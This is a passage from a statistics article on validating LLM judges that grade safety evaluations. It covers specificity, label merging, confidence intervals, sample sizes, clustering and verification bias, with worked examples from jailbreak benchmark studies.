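|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 130/140 = 92.9% | 53/60 = 88.3% | 130/137 = 94.9% |
| Complied | 24/30 = 80.0% | 159/170 = 93.5% | 24/35 = 68.6% |
| Deflected | 15/30 = 50.0% | 157/170 = 92.4% | 15/28 = 53.6% |

The judge finds only half of the deflections, but its specificity for that label is above 92%.

With three or more labels, a label's specificity also depends on the mix of other labels, because the judge may mistake some of them for it much more often than others. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), a paper on perception in autonomous systems, expresses the false-positive rate for a label as an average over the other labels, weighted by how common each one is. In the invented table, the judge mistakes 2 of 140 refusals for compliance (1.4%) but 9 of 30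 deflections (30%), which gives a specificity of 93.5%. If the same 170 responses were half refusals and half deflections, the same error rates would give 84.3%. A judge validated on a model that mostly refuses may therefore produce many more false positives on a model that often deflects, as models tend to do in languages they handle poorly. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for refusals and deflections avoids this problem.

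### What "per-class accuracy" means

"Per-class accuracy" usually means recall. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), for instance, describes recall as a model's predictive accuracy for the positive class. But it can have other meanings. Labatut and Cherifi (2011), in *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, list "producer's accuracy" as a name for recall and "user's accuracy" as a name for precision. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), a study of AI-generated physics problems, calculates (TP + TN)/N for each label and averages the results.

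For the deflected label in the invented table, these definitions give 50.0%, 53.6% and 86.0%. The last figure is high because the label is uncommon, and averaging it over the labels makes a judge look better still. Each wrong label counts as an error in two of the collapsed tables, the one for the true label and the one for the label the judge chose, and as a true negative in all the others. With $k$ labels, the average is therefore

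$$1 - \frac{2(1-\text{accuracy})}{k}$$

This gives 89.7% for the invented judge, whose ordinary accuracy is 84.5%. With ten labels, a judge that was wrong half the time would score 90%.

None of these figures is specificity. With two labels, the recall of the negative label is the specificity of the positive one, so the two recalls give a reader both sensitivity and specificity. With three labels, the recalls alone don't give specificity. Pooling the recalls of "refused" and "deflected" gives (130 + 15)/170 = 85.3%, below the 93.5% specificity for "complied", because the pooled figure counts confusions between refusal and deflection as errors and specificity does not.

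Macro recall, the unweighted average of the recalls, extends balanced accuracy to more than two labels. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that it equals the accuracy a classifier would have if every label were equally common. For the invented judge it is 74.3%, ten percentage points below the ordinary accuracy, mainly because of the missed deflections.

### Where judges confuse the labels

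Two validations from 2026 have enough detail to calculate one-against-the-rest rates. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six models that accept images or other media as well as text. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used five labels and agreed with the human label on 66.4% of 140 responses, with a kappa of 0.55. The human and shared counts below follow from the paper's precision and recall for each label.

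| Label | Human count | Judge count | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 31 | 50 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Partial compliance | 46 | 50 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Indirect refusal | 35 | 26 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Direct refusal | 13 | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Non-responsive | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The judge overstates harm more often than it misses it. It missed only 2 of the 31 full compliances but gave that label to 21 of the 109 other responses, a specificity of 88/109, or 80.7%. Wang and colleagues chose the sample to contain many responses that the judge had labelled compliant or partly compliant, so specificity in their full evaluation would be higher.

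Their figures only partly support their conclusion that the uncertainty is concentrated at the boundary between full and partial compliance. The counts, combined with the agreement they report after merging those two labels, imply that people had labelled 10 to 12 of the 21 false positives as partial compliance. People had labelled the other 9 to 11 as refusals or non-responses, and the classifier's mistake is more serious in those cases.

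*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine audio models on spoken harmful requests in five European languages and in mixtures of them. The judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each response as refusal, deflection or jailbroken (partial or full compliance). Two annotators each labelled the same 180 responses, 60 for each of the judge's labels. The next table compares the judge's labels with each annotator's, for 360 comparisons in total.

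| Human label | Judge: refusal | Judge: deflection | Judge: jailbroken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 106 | 1 | 0 | 107 |
| Deflection | 12 | 103 | 23 | 138 |
| Jailbroken | 2 | 16 | 97 | 115 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |

Agreement is 306/360, or 85.0%. Of the 54 disagreements, 39 are between deflection and jailbroken and only 2 are between refusal and jailbroken. The annotators also found the boundary between deflection and jailbroken difficult, which accounted for 21 of the 24 responses on which they disagreed with each other.

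In the table, the jailbroken label has a sensitivity of 84.3%, a specificity of 90.6% and a precision of 80.8%. All 23 false positives were deflections, so the specificity depends heavily on how many deflections the sample contains. Ceccatelli and colleagues report agreement "by label" of 88.3% for refusal, 85.8% for deflection and 80.8% for jailbroken. These figures are precisions, since each is a share of the judge's 120 uses of that label. For deflection, the judge's sensitivity was 74.6%, lower than its precision.

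Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that the disagreements don't affect the distinction between refusal and compliance that they emphasise in their findings. This argument is a good defence of their refusal rates but a weaker one of their jailbreak success rate, which counts the jailbroken label and so depends on the boundary where the judge and the annotators disagreed most.

### What merging labels does

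Evaluators often merge labels before publishing a rate, and they differ on how to count deflections. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a soft deflection as a refusal because the user receives nothing to act on. *Genesis Steering* (2026) counts off-topic and incoherent responses as neither refusals nor compliance. Both rules give the same compliance rate as long as the deflections stay in the denominator. The rate rises if an evaluator drops them. The invented judge's 35 compliance labels are 17.5% of all 200 responses but 20.3% of the 172 that it did not label as deflections.

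The SpeechJBB table shows what happens to the validation figures under each choice. Here the positive class is whichever group contains the jailbroken responses.

| Treatment of deflection | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate label | 85.0% | 0.78 | 84.3% | 90.6% | 80.8% |
| Merged with refusal | 88.6% | 0.74 | 84.3% | 90.6% | 80.8% |
| Merged with jailbroken | 95.8% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

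Merging deflection with refusal leaves the last three columns unchanged, because a one-against-the-rest calculation already groups those labels. Agreement rises only because confusions between refusal and deflection no longer count as errors. Merging deflection with jailbroken improves every figure, but the judge then detects non-refusal, which includes the empty answers that a measure of harmful compliance should exclude. This second merge also raises the share of positive human labels in this sample from 32% to 70%.

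A higher kappa after merging two labels is weak evidence that the merged labels are better. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in almost any table with three or more labels, merging some pair raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it. In one of his examples, each parent in 200 pairs chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child, and kappa was 0.49. Kappa becomes 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which two descriptions are merged. Warrens warns that a merged scale may be more reliable but make less sense as a measure.

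Merging can also move two rates in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues report a "hard" success rate that counts only full compliance and a "soft" one that adds partial compliance. The results below come from the same 140 responses, except for the human–human kappas, which come from 50 responses that two people labelled.

| | Full compliance only | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 29/31 = 93.5% | 74/77 = 96.1% |
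| Specificity | 88/109 = 80.7% | 37/63 = 58.7% |
| Precision | 29/50 = 58.0% | 74/100 = 74.0% |
| Judge–human kappa | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Human–human kappa | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Precision improves because positive verdicts double from 50 to 100 while false positives rise only from 21 to 26. Specificity gets worse because those 26 false positives now come from 63 negatives instead of 109. An evaluator who reported only one of the two rates could make the merge look like an improvement or a setback.

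Merging labels can help because people, and often judges, can apply broad labels more consistently than narrow ones. The human–human kappas above are consistent with this, although the judge's agreement with people did not improve. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges sort the responses of 21 models into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. They merged refusal and safe compliance for most of their analysis because the judges agreed substantially more on borderline responses that way. This seems reasonable for measuring harm, since neither label describes harmful help. They kept refusal separate when measuring how often models refuse harmless requests, because that measurement depends on distinguishing refusal from safe compliance.

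Merging labels can hide differences that matter. Wang and colleagues found similar rates of full compliance for two attacks: 28.5% of runs for Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and 27.5% for Violent Durian, which applies pressure from the first message. With partial compliance included, the rates are 72.6% and 36.2%. Merging deflection into refusal can also hide changes. When Ceccatelli and colleagues mixed two non-English languages in a request, the average refusal rate fell from 81.5% to 69.8%. Counting deflections as refusals would shrink that fall from about 12 points to less than 5, and would credit safety training for responses in which the model may simply have misunderstood the question.

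Merging labels can hide a judge that never detects compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models label the same 900 responses as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, never used the compliant label. It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of responses, because most were clear refusals. Of the 128 responses that Gemini labelled compliant, Llama labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusing. If an evaluator merges everything except compliance into one label, agreement rises to 85.8%, although Llama's sensitivity to compliance is zero. If the evaluator merges evasion with compliance instead, Llama's non-refusal rate is 20.0% and Gemini's is 28.4%, which looks like an ordinary difference in strictness. The reference judge is also a model, but human annotators found even more compliance than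 it did.

Bin Safi suggests that small judges react to the style of a response, because the grading instructions associate evasion with fiction and disclaimers, and many of the attacks asked for harmful content as stories. This explanation is untested. The failure is easy to detect without human labels, though. Llama's label counts were 720 refusing, 180 evasive and 0 compliant, and the lack of any compliant labels is a clear reason to read some of the responses labelled evasive.

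Human labels need the same care when their categories differ from the judge's. Bin Safi's annotators had a separate label, "sidestepped", for responses such as advice on protecting card data when the request was about stealing it. Among 39 responses that the reference judge called evasive, the annotator agreed on 48.7% if "sidestepped" counted as evasion and on 7.7% if it counted as refusal.

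## What 40 responses can and cannot show

All of these rates come from samples, which are often small because people have to read every response. *EADC* (2026), a benchmark of legal compliance, compares its judge's scores with a legal expert's on 36 responses and concludes that the judge is a reliable substitute for human evaluation. Several other recent papers use 50 responses. A judge that is right 95% of the time will label 40 out of 40 responses correctly about one time in eight, so a perfect score on 40 responses does not rule out a 5% error rate.

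### The binomial model and its intervals

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ responses at random, and the judge has the same probability $p$ of labelling each one correctly, whatever it did with the others. The number of correct labels, $X$, then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

Here $p$ is the judge's accuracy on all the responses the sample came from. The same model works for sensitivity if $n$ counts only the harmful responses, and for specificity if $n$ counts only the others.

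A confidence interval gives the values of $p$ that are reasonably compatible with the result. The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval takes this almost literally. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the accuracy at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the accuracy at which a result this bad or worse would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k} p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k} p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

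If every label is correct, the first sum has a single term, so $p_L^n = 0.025$. The lower limit is then $0.025^{1/n}$ and the upper limit is 1. For 40 out of 40, the lower limit is $0.025^{1/40}$, or 91.2%. For other results, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta$(x,\ n-x+1)$ and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta$(x+1,\ n-x)$, which software can compute.

The *Wilson* interval uses a normal approximation and has a closed formula. With $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

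$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Most introductory textbooks teach a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It fails badly on the results that judge validations usually produce.

| Correct labels | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 91.2% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
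| 39 of 40 | 86.8% to 99.9% | 87.1% to 99.6% | 92.7% to 102.3% |
| 38 of 40 | 83.1% to 99.4% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 88.2% to 101.8% |
| 4 of 4 | 39.8% to 100% | 51.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The textbook interval has zero width after a perfect score, even with only four responses, and it extends above 100% after a nearly perfect one. It is also too narrow in less extreme cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 40 observations and a true rate of 50%, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations of language models and found that the interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

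Both papers recommend the Wilson interval over the exact one. The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but often much more, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". The two intervals differ little with 40 responses but a lot with four. A judge with a sensitivity of 50% would catch four harmful responses out of four one time in 16, yet the Wilson interval for that result excludes 50%. An interval that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide when the purpose is to find out how bad a judge could be, so the intervals below are exact unless stated otherwise.

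Python's SciPy library calculates both the exact and Wilson intervals, for example with `binomtest(38, 40).proportion_ci(method="exact")` or `method="wilson"`. Neither interval works for scores such as F1 and the Matthews correlation, which are not simple proportions. For these, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, in which the analyst adds one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The analyst then draws a few thousand sets of proportions from that distribution, calculates the score for each set, and reports the range that holds the middle 95%.

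### Four harmful responses out of 40

Suppose that 4 of the 40 responses are harmful compliances. The judge misses two of them and labels the other 36 responses correctly.

| Rate | Correct | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83.1% to 99.4% |
| Specificity | 36 of 36 | 100% | 90.3% to 100% |
| Sensitivity | 2 of 4 | 50% | 6.8% to 93.2% |
| Precision | 2 of 2 | 100% | 15.8% to 100% |

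Only four of the 40 responses were harmful, so the interval for sensitivity is wide enough to include both a judge that finds one harmful response in ten and one that finds nine in ten. Even if the judge had caught all four, the lower limit would still be only 39.8%.

A validation sample can also contain too few negatives. *Reading Scene States* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that read images, validated GPT-4o-mini as a judge of attack success on 50 responses from one model. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 92% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.78. The annotators' majority labelled 80% of the attacks successful, and the judge labelled 72% successful. We can recover the confusion matrix from these figures. The judge disagreed with the majority on four responses and flagged four fewer, so all four disagreements must have been successful attacks that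 it missed. Sensitivity was therefore 36/40, or 90%, with an interval from 76.3% to 97.2%. Specificity was 10/10, but with only ten negatives the lower limit is 69.2%. The judge may well have a problem with false positives that this sample was too small to reveal.

Dividing the sample by language leaves even fewer responses in each group. If the 40 responses cover ten languages equally, each language has four. If a judge gets all four right in Swahili, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that language runs from 39.8% to 100%. If the whole sample contains only four harmful responses, at least six of the languages have none, and the evaluator can't estimate sensitivity in those languages. Chance will also produce differences between languages that look real. A judge with an accuracy of 90% in every language would get a perfect score in six or seven of the ten on average, and 75%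 or less in the others.

A larger sample has the same problem when it is divided among more labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 responses. The judge's labels matched 35 of that person's 38 compliance labels, 18 of 21 refusal labels and 14 of 15 clarification-request labels. The match rates for compliance and clarification are similar, at 92.1% and 93.3%, but their lower confidence limits are 78.6% and 68.1%.

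### A perfect score on 74 responses

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests, each in both English and Somali. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet labelled the 800 responses as refused, complied or unclear. Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, then checked a random sample of 80, balanced across seven categories of harm. Claude had declined to label six of these because of their content, which left 74 for comparison. Dahir and Claude agreed on all 74, for a kappa of 1.00.

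| Label | Agreed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 41 of 41 | 91.4% to 100% |
| Unclear | 27 of 27 | 87.2% to 100% |
| Complied | 6 of 6 | 54.1% to 100% |
| All responses | 74 of 74 | 95.1% to 100% |

Matching all six compliances, the class that matters most in a safety evaluation, is weak evidence that the judge rarely misses one. A judge that missed three in ten compliances would still match all six about 12% of the time. The kappa adds no further evidence, because it is 1.00 whenever two labellers agree on every response and use more than one label, however few responses they labelled.

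Dahir attributes the perfect agreement to the responses being easy to tell apart. Refusals were mostly short and formulaic, and unclear responses were obviously incoherent or in the wrong language. Dahir expects more disagreement where models comply partially or with hedges. Dahir also translated the prompts and could see the judge's label and reason while checking each response, and so describes the exercise as "a consistency check rather than an independent verification". Dahir proposes adding a second native annotator who can't see the judge's labels, and a second judge from another developer.

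This caution is justified, and it applies to the interval as well as the estimate. A person who can see the judge's answer is more likely to agree with it. The binomial formula doesn't account for this, so the lower limit of 54.1% is too high. Dahir could also have learned more in less time by checking every response that Claude labelled as complied, since there were only 48 in the whole evaluation and Dahir checked 80 responses. That would have established the label's precision, though not the judge's sensitivity.

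### The rule of three and sample sizes

Evaluators can also work backwards from the assurance they need to the number of responses. The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If the judge's true error rate is $e$, it makes no errors on $n$ independent responses with probability $(1-e)^n$. The largest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

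$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-e) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small $e$, $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$, so $e \approx 3/n$. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. If something has not happened in $n$ trials, its rate is probably no higher than $3/n$. For 40 responses, the rule gives 7.5%, and the exact solution is 7.2%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in a 1983 medical paper on how to interpret a count of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit for the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare an operation the method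 of choice based on one such series.

The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side, because the evaluator only wants to know how bad the judge could be. The two-sided intervals above put 2.5% on each side, so their lower limit for the same 40 correct labels is 91.2%, compared with 92.8% for the one-sided limit. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among popular frequentist methods, only the one-sided exact limit gives the rule. The one-sided Wilson limit, for instance, is closer to $2.7/n$.

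To show that specificity is above some value $s$, an evaluator needs enough negatives for $s^n$ to be no more than 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln s}$$

The evaluator therefore needs 59 negatives classified without an error to show a specificity above 95%, and 299 to show one above 99%. Allowing one or two errors requires a larger sample. The sizes below come from the binomial formula, at one-sided 95% confidence.

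| To show a specificity | No false positives | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The first column gives minimum sample sizes, and a good judge can easily fail a test that small. A judge whose true specificity is 98% has only a 30% chance of classifying 59 negatives without a false positive, and even at 99% the chance is 55%. With 124 negatives and two errors allowed, the 99% judge passes 87% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the column before looking at the labels. If the evaluator finds a false positive in the first 59 and then extends the sample to 93, a bad judge gets a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

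The same sample sizes apply to sensitivity, but only harmful compliances count toward them. To find 59 harmful compliances, an evaluator needs a random sample of about 590 responses if 10% are harmful, or almost 3,000 if 2% are. Oversampling responses that are likely to be harmful reduces the work, as long as the calculations account for it.

An evaluator who wants to estimate sensitivity, rather than get a pass or fail result, can choose a sample size with the textbook formula $z^2p(1-p)/d^2$. This is roughly the number of responses needed to estimate a rate near $p$ to within $d$, and it is accurate enough for planning if the rate isn't too close to 0 or 1. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 harmful compliances. Estimating it to within two and a half points takes four times as many.

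### Several responses to the same prompt

All of these calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. They often aren't, because an evaluation may contain several responses to each prompt, from different models or from repeated runs. If a prompt is ambiguous or uses a word that the judge misunderstands, the judge may get most of the responses to it wrong. In the Telugu part of *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), for example, four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Further responses to the same prompt therefore provide less new information about the judge than responses to new prompts would.

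Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each prompt has $m$ responses, it is approximately

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all responses to a prompt are the same. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent responses that would give the same precision. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to classifier validation and notes that the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{\text{DEFF}}$. For example, a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22%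 wider.

The effect can be much larger than that. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how much Google's Gemini models flatter their users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15. The 8,830 responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The paper reports this and shows that its main findings hold in a test that compares whole prompts.

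That correlation describes the models' behaviour. The correlation between a judge's errors could be higher or lower, but the same value gives an idea of how clustering affects a small validation sample. Suppose the 40 responses are four answers to each of ten prompts, and the judge labels all of them correctly.

| Correlation within prompts | Effective sample size | Approximate lower limit after a perfect score |
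|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 91.2% |
| 0.171 | 26 | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 69.2% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, as this table does, is only a rough approximation. When the score is perfect, the evaluator also can't estimate the correlation in the usual way, from how errors group together, because there are no errors. The cautious choice is to count prompts instead of responses, as in the last row.

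If the sample contains some errors, evaluators can adjust their intervals for clustering. In the earlier confusion matrix example, Zhou and colleagues audited 185 responses that covered only 118 different harmful behaviours. They calculated their intervals by behaviour, which gave 0.59 to 0.91 for the main judge's kappa of 0.78 on harmful compliance. This adjustment also needs a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, standard errors adjusted for clustering were still too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

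A simpler option is to avoid the problem by using each prompt only once in the validation sample. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) did this when validating a panel of three refusal judges on 50 responses.

### Responses already used to tune the judge

Evaluators usually improve a judge by running it on some responses, reading the ones it got wrong, and rewriting its instructions. If they repeat this on the same 40 responses until the judge gets all 40 right, the perfect score doesn't show how accurate the judge will be on new responses. Some of the changes will work on those too and some will fit only the original 40, and evaluators can't tell which from the score.

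Choosing between prompts has the same effect even if nobody reads the errors. Suppose an evaluator tries ten versions of a prompt, each with a true accuracy of 90%. A single version has a 22% chance of getting at least 38 out of 40. If the versions made their errors independently, the chance that at least one of the ten reached 38 would be 92%. In practice they would make many of the same errors, which lowers this chance, but the best score would still tend to be higher than the true accuracy. A confidence interval around the best score doesn't correct for this, because the formula is meant for a single version tested once.

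The remedy is to validate on responses that were not used in the tuning. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people react to policy risks, used a language model to sort their written answers. Two people and the model first labelled three sets of 20 answers, and the people revised the instructions after each set. The researchers then froze the instructions and validated the model on 200 new answers, excluding the earlier 60 from the result. The two people labelled the new answers without conferring or seeing the model's labels.

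Human labelling rules need the same separation, because an annotator who adjusts the definition of harm while looking at a judge's errors can also raise agreement with the judge. Wan and colleagues wrote their criterion for a successful attack after labelling 520 responses from an earlier run, and fixed it before labelling the 1,040 responses in their results. They excluded the earlier 520 from those results and hid the evaluators' verdicts from the annotator. Once someone changes the judge in response to its errors on a validation sample, that sample has become a tuning sample, and the changed judge needs a new validation sample.

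### What a small check can catch

Reading 40 responses takes an hour or two, and there is good reason to do it because some judges are bad enough to reject on very little evidence. The next table gives the chance that a judge with a given error rate makes at least one error, and at least four errors, on 40 independent responses. The last column applies the same rate to the harmful responses alone, assuming there are four.

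| True error rate | At least one error in 40 | At least four errors in 40 | At least one miss among 4 harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.99% | 97.2% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 18.5% |
| 2% | 55.4% | 0.8% | 7.8% |

An evaluator will almost certainly notice a judge that is wrong about one response in five. But the first column overstates what small checks can show, because the evaluator can't conclude much from a single error. One error is the most likely result for a judge with an error rate of 2.5%, but it is also compatible with a rate of 13%. An evaluator who rejects a judge only after four errors will still almost always reject one with a 20% error rate, but will reject one with a 10% rate only a little more than half the time. The check is also much weaker for harmful compliance. A judge that misses one harmful response in five will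 classify all four harmful responses correctly 41% of the time.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of how refusal works inside reasoning models, includes a small but useful check that compared two refusal detectors on 50 hand-labelled responses. The published rates imply 25 refusals and 25 compliant responses. A list of stock phrases identified all the compliant responses but only 9 of the 25 refusals, or 36%, with a confidence interval from 18.0% to 57.5%. Even the upper limit is too low for the list to be usable, so rejecting it didn't require a larger sample. A version of Meta's Llama Guard found 21 of the 25 refusals, and the researchers adopted it. The evidence for Llama Guard is weaker than the evidence against the phrase list, because the interval for its 84% extends down to 63.9%.

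Small checks can also give an early indication of which way a judge errs. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that its panel of judges agreed with the human majority on 45 of 50 responses, with a Wilson interval of 78.6% to 95.7%. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the response a refusal and most of the annotators did not. This suggests a consistent bias, though five errors would all fall on the same side one time in 16 even if each were equally likely to go either way. The annotators were also split two to one on all five, so these were difficult cases.

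In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had labelled a harmful response safe. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 500 samples, so the researchers could conclude that their published rates of harm were probably too low. On 40 responses, the same judge would have made about three errors, and all three would be of the same kind a quarter of the time by chance.

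## Choosing the responses and trusting the human labels

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in sampling. They assume that the evaluator drew the labelled responses at random from those the judge is meant to classify, and that the human labels are correct. If either assumption is false, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the resulting bias.

### Which responses to label

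Suppose a judge has flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, and the evaluator can pay for 40 human labels. The simplest design is to draw the 40 at random from all 1,000. The evaluator can then calculate every rate in the confusion matrix directly, because on average the sample has the same mix as the whole. But only about four of the 40 will be flagged, too few to estimate precision well. Harmful responses will probably be almost as scarce.

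The evaluator could instead draw 20 flagged responses and 20 unflagged ones. The precision estimate would then use 20 labels rather than about four, and it would need no adjustment because the 20 are a random sample of the judge's flags. The sensitivity and specificity estimates would need adjusting, because flagged responses make up half of this sample but only a tenth of the evaluation.

A third option is to collect responses whose true status is already known, such as 20 harmful answers and 20 refusals from an older dataset. This gives sensitivity and specificity directly, but not precision or prevalence, because the evaluator decided how many harmful responses to include. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that medical studies with this design also tend to select patients whose condition is clearer than in practice. The equivalent here would be a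 set of complete answers and flat refusals, without the partial and evasive responses that judges find hardest.

### Reweighting and verification bias

Say the evaluator draws 20 of the 100 flagged responses and 20 of the 900 unflagged ones, and finds that 14 of the flagged responses and 1 of the unflagged responses are harmful. Each labelled response represents 100/20 = 5 responses in the flagged group and 900/20 = 45 in the unflagged group. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives estimated totals for the whole evaluation.

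| | Labelled sample (40) | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and harmful | 14 | 70 |
| Flagged but not harmful | 6 | 30 |
| Unflagged but harmful | 1 | 45 |
| Unflagged and not harmful | 19 | 855 |
| Precision | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Specificity | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 92.5% |

In the raw figures, the judge appears to find nearly all the harmful responses but raise many false alarms. In the reweighted figures, it misses about four in ten harmful responses and rarely flags a harmless one.

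Precision is the same in both columns because all flagged responses have the same weight, which cancels. *Dear Algo* (2026), a study of search and recommendation, used this property to audit its relevance judge. It sampled 300 of 48,876 items for human rating, oversampling the judge's two rarer labels, and needed weights only for figures that combined several of the judge's labels.

In general, let the judge flag $N_1$ responses and leave $N_0$ unflagged. If people label $n_1$ and $n_0$ of these and find $h_1$ and $h_0$ harmful, then

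$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{N_1\frac{h_1}{n_1}}{N_1\frac{h_1}{n_1} + N_0\frac{h_0}{n_0}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{N_0\left(1-\frac{h_0}{n_0}\right)}{N_0\left(1-\frac{h_0}{n_0}\right) + N_1\left(1-\frac{h_1}{n_1}\right)}$$

Statisticians call the error in the raw figures *verification bias*. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) credits the term and this correction to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. The problem is common in medicine because doctors order invasive follow-up tests mainly for patients whose first test was positive. In one of Alonzo's examples, 487 patients with chest pain had a heart scan, and doctors then checked the arteries of 62.5% of those with a positive scan but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. Sensitivity was 74.1% and specificity 65.0% when calculated from the checked patients alone, compared with 24.0% and 94.4% after correction.

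Some of the safety figures given earlier have the same bias. For the jailbroken label in SpeechJBB, the sensitivity of 84.3% and specificity of 90.6% are unweighted figures from a sample in which Ceccatelli and colleagues drew 60 responses for each of the judge's three labels. If the judge had labelled 80% of all responses as refusals and 10% as each of the others, reweighting would give a sensitivity of 75.2% and a specificity of 97.9%.

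### How much one response can matter

In the worked example, the reweighted sensitivity depends heavily on one unflagged response. The estimate would be 100% if the annotator had called that response harmless, and 43.8% if a second unflagged response had been harmful. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in published medical work. One study of a screening test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no false negatives among the patients checked. A single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

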